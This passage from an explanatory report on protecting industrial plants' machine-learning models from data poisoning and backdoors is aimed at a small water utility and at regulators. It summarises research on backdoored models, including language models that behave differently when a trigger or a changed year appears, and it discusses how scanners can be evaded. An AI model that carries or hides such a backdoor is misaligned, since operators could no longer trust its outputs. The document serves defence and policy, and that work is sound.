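NSA tells operators to remove statistically unusual data, but also to keep training data representative and to identify unusual cases that could make a model malfunction. It also says that "suspicious data should not be stored". This is poor advice for a plant, because deleting the data could destroy the evidence of an attack or the only record of a fault.

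It would be better to keep flagged data out of training until an engineer has compared it with the maintenance log or another instrument. Reviewing 109 flagged windows at five minutes each would take about nine hours a week, which a small utility may not be able to spare. The town can leave unreviewed windows out of the anomaly detector's training data, because it has thousands of ordinary ones and can tolerate a few extra false alarms. But it should postpone retraining a model that predicts pump failures until someone has reviewed the flagged data.

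## Can testing find a backdoor in a finished model?

The vendor may not have screened the training data, and screening can't catch later edits to the weights. The town can still test the finished detector. Some tests find backdoors, but no test can show that a model has none. Researchers have tried the newest scanning methods mainly on language models, which are very different from a small detector trained on sensor readings.

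### What 3,000 passes are worth

Suppose the town runs the detector on 3,000 test cases and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The town can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of tests n without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

This holds only for inputs like those tested, and only if the cases are independent. Neighbouring windows of sensor data are nearly identical, so 3,000 consecutive windows from one quiet week provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent cases.

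Suppose the detector has a backdoor triggered by an odd pattern in the flow readings that occurs by chance in one window in a million. The 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including it. In ordinary operation the backdoor would cause a failure rate of 0.0001%, far below the limit. During an attack the rate could be 100%, because the attacker decides when the pattern appears.

Searching for the trigger by brute force is impractical. Five signals, each with 20 distinguishable levels, have 3.2 million possible combinations at a single moment and about 10 trillion over two consecutive readings.

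*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks its accuracy on held-out data. The classifier passes, but the seller can still get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application. The trigger may also be something ordinary that the testers never vary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes language models that pass standard safety evaluations but stop behaving well when the current year stated in their instructions changes.

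### A simulated power grid and two robot arms

There is little experimental evidence on backdoors in industrial systems, and both of the 2026 studies described here have weak designs.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a model to recognise voltage faults in a simulated distribution network, the IEEE 123-bus test feeder. The model matches a graph of the network's readings with a written description of the network's condition. Their attacker poisoned 10% to 40% of the training data so that the model would report faults as normal operation whenever a trigger was present.

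On clean data, the backdoored model was 84% accurate and a model trained without poisoning was 87% accurate. A buyer would need more than 2,000 test cases for each model to distinguish those figures reliably, and would rarely have the unpoisoned model for comparison. The paper claims success with 10% poisoning, but it shows the attack's effect only in graphs of F1 scores and gives no success rate. It is also a preprint, tests no defence and assumes an attacker who takes part in training. If the town's detector was trained on a year of data, 10% would be more than five weeks of it.

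In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained control models for two physical commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, on recorded demonstrations. The tasks were sorting screws by colour and packing parts. The researchers altered five demonstrations, 10% of the total, so that the arm would drop an item when a common workshop object was in view.

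| Task and arm | Task completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sorting, xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Packing, FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Packing, xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Dropping a screw does not break any limit on joint position, torque or force, so a safety monitor that checks only those limits would allow it. The paper claims that the poison did not harm normal performance, but it reports no results for an arm trained without poison. With ten runs per cell, a score of 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

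Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that runs while the arm works. It separates the objects involved in the task from the rest of the camera image, finds areas outside the task that attract the model's attention, and removes them before the image reaches the model. In five runs with the trigger present, the attack succeeded once with this defence, compared with three or four times after retraining the model on clean data. A difference of one against four could easily be luck. The task completion counts are more convincing, because the arm completed all five runs with the defence and none of the five after retraining. However, it is unclear how the arm could complete all five runs if one attack succeeded.

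On a small industrial computer, the defence reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. It would miss a trigger on the workpiece or the arm because it does not alter those parts of the image. The study is a workshop paper, and its authors call it preliminary.

### 250 documents

The best evidence on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs comes from a joint study of language models by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

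The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, so a supplier can't rely on a large clean dataset to dilute the poison.

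The study has important limits for a plant. It covered simple behaviours: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and answering harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters. The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not apply to an autoencoder trained on tank levels.

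Plants use language models mostly for support work, such as summarising shift logs or drafting maintenance instructions. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish would be a nuisance, but someone would notice at once. A backdoor that left out one isolation step whenever a certain pump was mentioned would be far more dangerous, but nobody has shown how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to create one. The plant can't inspect the web text used to train such a model, so an engineer should check the model's instructions against the approved procedure, and the model should not be able to change plant settings.

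### Scanning the model's files

Scanners use a model's internals to narrow the search for a backdoor. Early *trigger reconstruction* tools, such as Neural Cleanse (2019), searched for an input that made the model switch to a suspicious output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Microsoft scanner for language models.

The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A phrase scores highly if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if only one answer remains likely. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

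*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's output varies, and that Microsoft has tested it only on language models.

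A reconstructed trigger may look nothing like the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that most of the triggers its search found were garbled characters, yet on average they worked almost as well as the attackers' own. Blocking the garbled version would leave the real trigger working. Finding a trigger also doesn't prove sabotage, because honestly trained models can have inputs that make them misbehave. By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for one backdoored model, its method found phrases related in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor.

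*Activation inspection* examines a model's internal numbers as it processes an input. In a 2024 experiment reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a simple classifier trained on these numbers recognised triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, without having seen the trigger. This means a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. AUROC is not a detection rate, and if triggers are rare, most alarms could still be false. In newer work on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Some of the internal features that revealed a trigger did not control the backdoor behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable it.

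*SpecGuard* (2026) avoids a search by comparing a running model's answers with a smaller model's predictions. A sharp disagreement suggests that a backdoor has been triggered. The comparison fails if the smaller model has learned the same backdoor.

*Weight scanning* needs no inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed the weights of a suspect model with how it changed those of clean models. The method at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, only because they were trained with a smaller learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms. The threshold for one family of models is still based on a single clean example.

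| Method | Access it needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Microsoft) | Model files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Activation inspection (*LLM Forensics*) | Internal activations and examples of the trigger | Nearly all triggered prompts | Very few |
| Comparison during use (*SpecGuard*) | A second, clean model | All but 0.0–0.3% of triggered queries | Mostly on short answers |
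| Weight scanning (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | Weights before and after fine-tuning, plus clean models | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models after rescaling |

These rates are not directly comparable, because two count models and two count inputs, and the backdoors differed. The researchers planted all the backdoors themselves. An attacker who knows which scanner a buyer uses can try to design a backdoor that evades it.

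For the water plant, the access column matters most. The town holds the detector's files, so it could in principle scan them, but someone would first have to adapt these methods to sensor data and measure their error rates again. A plant that rents a language model over the internet has no files to scan and must rely on the provider.

### Retraining on trusted data

An owner can try to remove a backdoor by training the model further on clean data, even without knowing whether it has one, but the results are mixed. Further training did little to weaken the robot arm's backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a specialised method that disturbs the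 model's internal activations during training, although only for the models tested.

Training from scratch is much stronger, because nothing in the old weights carries over. It is too expensive for a large language model but practical for the town's small detector. An independent laboratory could train a second detector on the sealed historian data, using code it has reviewed, and run both detectors on the same live readings. If only the vendor's detector fails to raise an alarm during an overflow, that is a reason to investigate. Any poison already in the historian data would affect both detectors.

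### What the 2022 theorem rules out

The failures of a particular scanner might only mean that somebody needs to build a better one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors no better scanner is possible, as long as certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T behaves almost identically on an honestly trained model h and a backdoored one h̃:

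|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]| ≈ 0

The test T outputs 1 when it flags a model. If T caught 90% of these backdoors, it would also flag about 90% of clean models.

The paper has two main results. The first shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier, but it covers only testers who can run the model without looking inside. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model changes its answer when part of the input contains a valid one. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the check, because the attacker can build it to survive ordinary weight updates.

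The second result is more troubling, because the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who can examine the whole model and its training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which fit a linear model to randomly chosen waves, and a network with a single layer of random units. It does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in the town's autoencoder.

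The theorem does undermine one check on the vendor, which is to have a laboratory repeat the training. If the laboratory uses the vendor's random numbers, it may reproduce the backdoor and report a perfect match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers instead, which the town could do by choosing the seed each week.

Backdoors planted through poisoned data may be easier to uncover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. The model must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. In tests on four language models, when the rule was simple enough to learn, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule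 was too complex, both sides did no better than chance.

This result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, which concerns attackers who alter the model directly or tamper with its random numbers. It also doesn't appear to cover the power-grid attack, which altered the readings but left the labels correct. The preprint also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs. A plant is unlikely to have these before an incident, but it might have them afterwards if it kept the detector's inputs from that night.

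### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In response to the theorem, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense that does not rely on detecting the backdoor. The method queries the model on random, ordinary inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input, which the model never receives.

A simplified version works for the water balance. Suppose a purchased model predicts how fast the tank's level rises from the difference between inflow and outflow, and the town wants the prediction for a difference of 2 cubic metres an hour. An attacker may have made that input a trigger. The town runs the model on 3 and 1 instead, gets 0.75 and 0.25 metres an hour, and subtracts to get 0.5. It then repeats this with other random pairs and combines the results, so that a few wrong outputs don't change the answer.

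The subtraction works because the true relationship is linear. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of the defence work for relationships that are close to linear or polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average, which ordinary testing can establish. The defence needs no access to the weights, so it could work even on a rented model.

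It guarantees that the answers will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but those answers can still be wrong if the true relationship is noisy. The older idea of adding random noise to the input is weaker, because an attacker can corrupt every answer near the trigger. The proofs don't cover the town's anomaly detector unless someone can show that the correct alarm decision follows one of these simple forms, which nobody has done for 51 interacting signals like those in SWaT.

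## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Power companies in North America must check the source and integrity of software before installing it on important grid systems, if the supplier offers a way to do so. From December 2027, the EU will require providers of some AI systems to guard against data poisoning. Neither set of rules mentions signed model manifests or hash registries. The most detailed official advice on signatures and poisoning is voluntary.

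The table compares the main texts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the CIP standards for the grid. The IEC 62443 standards and those from ETSI, a European standards body, are voluntary, but a customer can require them in a contract.

| Text | Legal force | Main control | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-010 | Binding | Check the source and integrity of software before installation | Companies that run high- and medium-impact grid systems | In force, with a wider version from 2028 |
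| CIP-013 | Binding | Plan for supply-chain risk, including checks on vendor software | The same companies | In force, with a revision due by March 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Measures against data poisoning and records of training data | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Protection of programs, data and settings from unauthorised change | Manufacturers | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
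| IEC 62443-4-2 | Certifiable | Ability to check software, configuration and other information | Makers of industrial components who want certification | Published in 2019 |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary standard | Published digests for model components; records of training data | Developers who claim to follow it | Published in 2025 |
| AI data security guidance | Advice | Signed datasets, digests and provenance records | Organisations that use AI | May 2025 |
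| OT principles | Advice | Testing, oversight, vendor transparency and fallbacks | Operators of critical infrastructure | December 2025 |

### The two joint guides

NSA wrote the May 2025 guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists ten practices for protecting AI data. Several concern provenance and integrity, including digests, signatures and an append-only ledger. The rest are mostly general data security, such as encryption, access control and secure deletion. Under the guidance, an organisation that takes in someone else's dataset should sign it on arrival to make later changes detectable. For a model that someone else trained, the guidance calls for assurances about the training data rather than a signature on the weights.

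NSA also concedes that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering bad data out of the largest models' training sets. A regulator that wanted to require poisoning checks would have the same difficulty.

The December 2025 principles come from nine agencies in seven countries. According to their disclaimer, they impose no requirements, and any action an operator takes under them is voluntary. CISA and its partners ask operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether an established technology would do the job, assign responsibility for AI decisions, and keep people and fallbacks in place. They also want vendors to let operators switch AI features off, and to tell customers about any signs the vendors find that a model can give improper advice.

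The OT principles mention data poisoning twice, once as a threat to OT datasets and once as something to add to threat models, and refer readers to NSA's guidance for more on protecting data. The full text never mentions signing models or checking their digests, so an operator who read only the OT principles would not learn how to check a delivered model.

The agencies say that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to IT environments. They warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, and that auditors may struggle to trace a model's decisions. They still refer operators to three ETSI documents, but advise them to judge whether each one fits their plant.

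### What the grid rules cover

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards, including CIP-010. The version now in force requires a company to verify who supplied a piece of software, and that nobody has altered it, before changing a system's recorded baseline. *Supply Chain Considerations*, written by Barragan for Texas RE, a regional body that oversees compliance, reports that supply-chain risk is a focus of compliance monitoring in 2026. It recommends recording each file's name, its digest, the source used for comparison and the result, and having one person download the software and another sign off the check.

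FERC (2026) approved a new set of CIP standards in March. Among them, NERC's *CIP-010-5* covers any installation of operating systems, firmware, software or patches, whether or not the system has a baseline. The older rule did not apply to a new system with no baseline yet. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the start date as 1 April 2028. But the formula it quotes, the first quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026, seems to give 1 July 2028, so companies should confirm the date with NERC.

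Both versions apply only if the software's source provides a way to check it. If a vendor publishes no signature or digest, CIP-010 doesn't require the company to find another method. CIP-013 partly fills this gap. Alrich (2020) explains in *Advice on CIP-010-3 R1.6* that CIP-013 separately requires a process for verifying vendor software, and that the company has to consider the risk in each situation.

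Suppose a transmission company buys an anomaly detector like the town's. The program that runs the model is plainly software, but the weights are harder to classify. If the vendor delivers all four files as one software update, the company should check the whole update. If the vendor sends only new weights each week, the company could argue that it has received data and installed no software. NERC's requirement on configuration changes doesn't mention models or training data. A CISA note on bills of materials describes AI systems as software systems, which supports treating weights as software, but CISA's advice doesn't bind NERC. It is safer to treat weights, scaling and settings as software, since altering any of them can stop the detector from raising alarms.

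CIP-010 is much harder to apply to training data. A company doesn't install a year of historian readings, so it could comply fully with the rule and still train its detector on falsified data.

The new standard also covers some models because it requires companies to authorise changes that alter how certain cybersecurity controls behave. New weights for an attack detector could be such a change if the company counts the detector among those controls. The requirement probably would not apply to new weights for a model that predicts transformer failures.

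NERC's standards don't apply to the town because they cover the power grid. If the town is in the United States, the federal water infrastructure law of 2018 may require it to assess risks to its electronic systems, but does not require it to verify a model's signature.

### Standards for products and models

Part 4-2 of IEC 62443 sets requirements for individual industrial components, such as PLCs and the software that runs beside them. A component must be able to perform or support integrity checks on software, configuration and other information, and higher security levels add authenticity checks. Model weights fit easily under "other information", so it matters less here whether they count as software. Training data could also fit while a component stores it, but the standard doesn't require a check that the readings were true when they arrived.

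Certification shows that a component has a capability, but the operator may leave it switched off, as with OPC UA.

ETSI's baseline is the most specific about AI. It tells developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. This explicitly covers weights, whether or not they are considered software. A published hash is weaker than a signed manifest, however, because an intruder on the vendor's site could replace both the hash and the model. The baseline also tells developers to document where and when they obtained public training data, because they may discover poisoning only after training.

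### The EU's two laws

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and *model poisoning*. The Act defines model poisoning as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The provider's technical documentation must also describe the provenance of the training data and how it was labelled and cleaned. The Act lets providers choose their methods, so it doesn't require signatures or hash trees.

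These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved them to the two dates in the table.

The town's detector might fall outside the high-risk category. According to the Act's introductory notes, a component intended solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component, while a system that monitors water pressure may be one. If the vendor sells the detector only for spotting intruders, it would probably fall outside the category. It could fall inside if the vendor sells the same network as a warning system for overflows from any cause, even though the poisoning risk is identical.

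The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the vendor. The town, as the user, mainly has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the town trained a high-risk model itself and put it into service under its own name, it would take on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning, the Act allows the provider to describe planned changes at the first assessment, so weekly retraining need not require a new assessment every week.

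The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including many industrial products. It defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code, so a file of model weights may not count as software. This makes little difference for a model inside a product, because the manufacturer must protect stored data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes, and distribute updates securely. The manufacturer doesn't have to check whether a customer's historian data was accurate before training a model on it.

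Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main design duties generally won't apply to a product first sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later, so many PLCs that will still be running in the 2030s are exempt from those design duties.

### Should provenance checks be compulsory?

There appear to be no published figures on how many plants verify model signatures or trace their training data, so nobody can say how well voluntary advice has worked. Plants have been slow to adopt secure industrial protocols, which have been available for two decades, and this is a reason to doubt that the advice has worked well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because upgrading a controller costs far more than checking a file.

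The best argument for a mandate is that a plant can't verify what its vendor doesn't sign. A small town has little power to demand signatures, but a rule for vendors would help all their customers. *NAESB 1b language supporting NERC CIP R1 1.6* (Brooks, 2026) proposes a contract clause requiring suppliers to provide a way to verify each product and patch. Brooks has a commercial interest because he works for a security company, but the clause would remove the main exception in CIP-010. It still depends on the buyer getting the vendor to accept it.

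In 2024 FERC proposed a more demanding rule that would have required power companies to validate the completeness and accuracy of information from vendors during procurement. After written comments and a workshop, FERC (2025) declined to require this and encouraged companies to do it voluntarily. But it ordered NERC to strengthen the rules on identifying and responding to supply-chain risks, and to extend them to other devices on the same protected networks. NERC has until 18 March 2027 to submit the changes, and NERC (2026) was briefing the industry on them in May.

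A duty to validate a vendor's statements about its AI training data would be hard to meet, because a power company would need access to the data, the code and perhaps the training machines. Checking that a delivered file matches a signed list takes seconds and has a clear result. A law can reasonably require everyone to check files this way, and require validation of the vendor's statements only for models that could cause serious harm.

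Companies can also comply without becoming more secure. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*, an opinion article, passes on reports that some power companies sent security questionnaires to suppliers and then ignored the answers. That is hearsay, but the accepted ways of meeting CIP-010 show how it could happen. NATF's *Software Integrity & Authenticity* (2017), which NERC endorsed for an earlier version of the standard, accepts several methods besides signatures:

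- **A secure download.** A company can identify the source by the certificate of the website that hosts the update. If an intruder has replaced the file on the vendor's own site, the certificate is still valid.
- **Encryption.** A vendor can encrypt the software so that only the intended recipient can open it. But anyone with the recipient's public key can encrypt a malicious file in the same way, so encryption alone doesn't show who sent it.
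- **A central store.** A company can verify software once, put it in a secure repository and install it from there without checking again. This saves work, but misses any change made inside the repository.

NATF also recommends stronger methods, such as getting the digest through a different channel from the software. An auditor could accept the weaker methods, so a company that wants real protection has to do more than the minimum.

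The amount of work depends heavily on automation. If the town's engineers spent 30 minutes (an invented figure) checking and recording each weekly package, they would need 26 hours a year. NERC requires power companies to keep evidence for three years, which would mean 156 records for one model. NATF's guidance allows a company to skip separate evidence for each update if its software automatically blocks anything unsigned. With such a system, most of the work is setting it up and handling failures.

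Old equipment makes some controls harder to require than others. CISA notes that many plants rely on older equipment without standard data formats. If every sensor had to sign its readings, those plants would have to replace working instruments. They could keep them if vendors were instead required to sign complete model packages, because a modern staging machine can check each package before it reaches the old equipment.

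There is a good case for requiring vendors to sign their models, provided the signature covers every file that affects the model's behaviour. The case for requiring poisoning detection is weaker, because regulators have no agreed test to specify, and a fixed limit on flagged data could push operators to delete records of rare faults to pass. Until better tests exist, regulators could require operators of high-consequence models to document which checks they ran, what those checks flagged and what an engineer decided.
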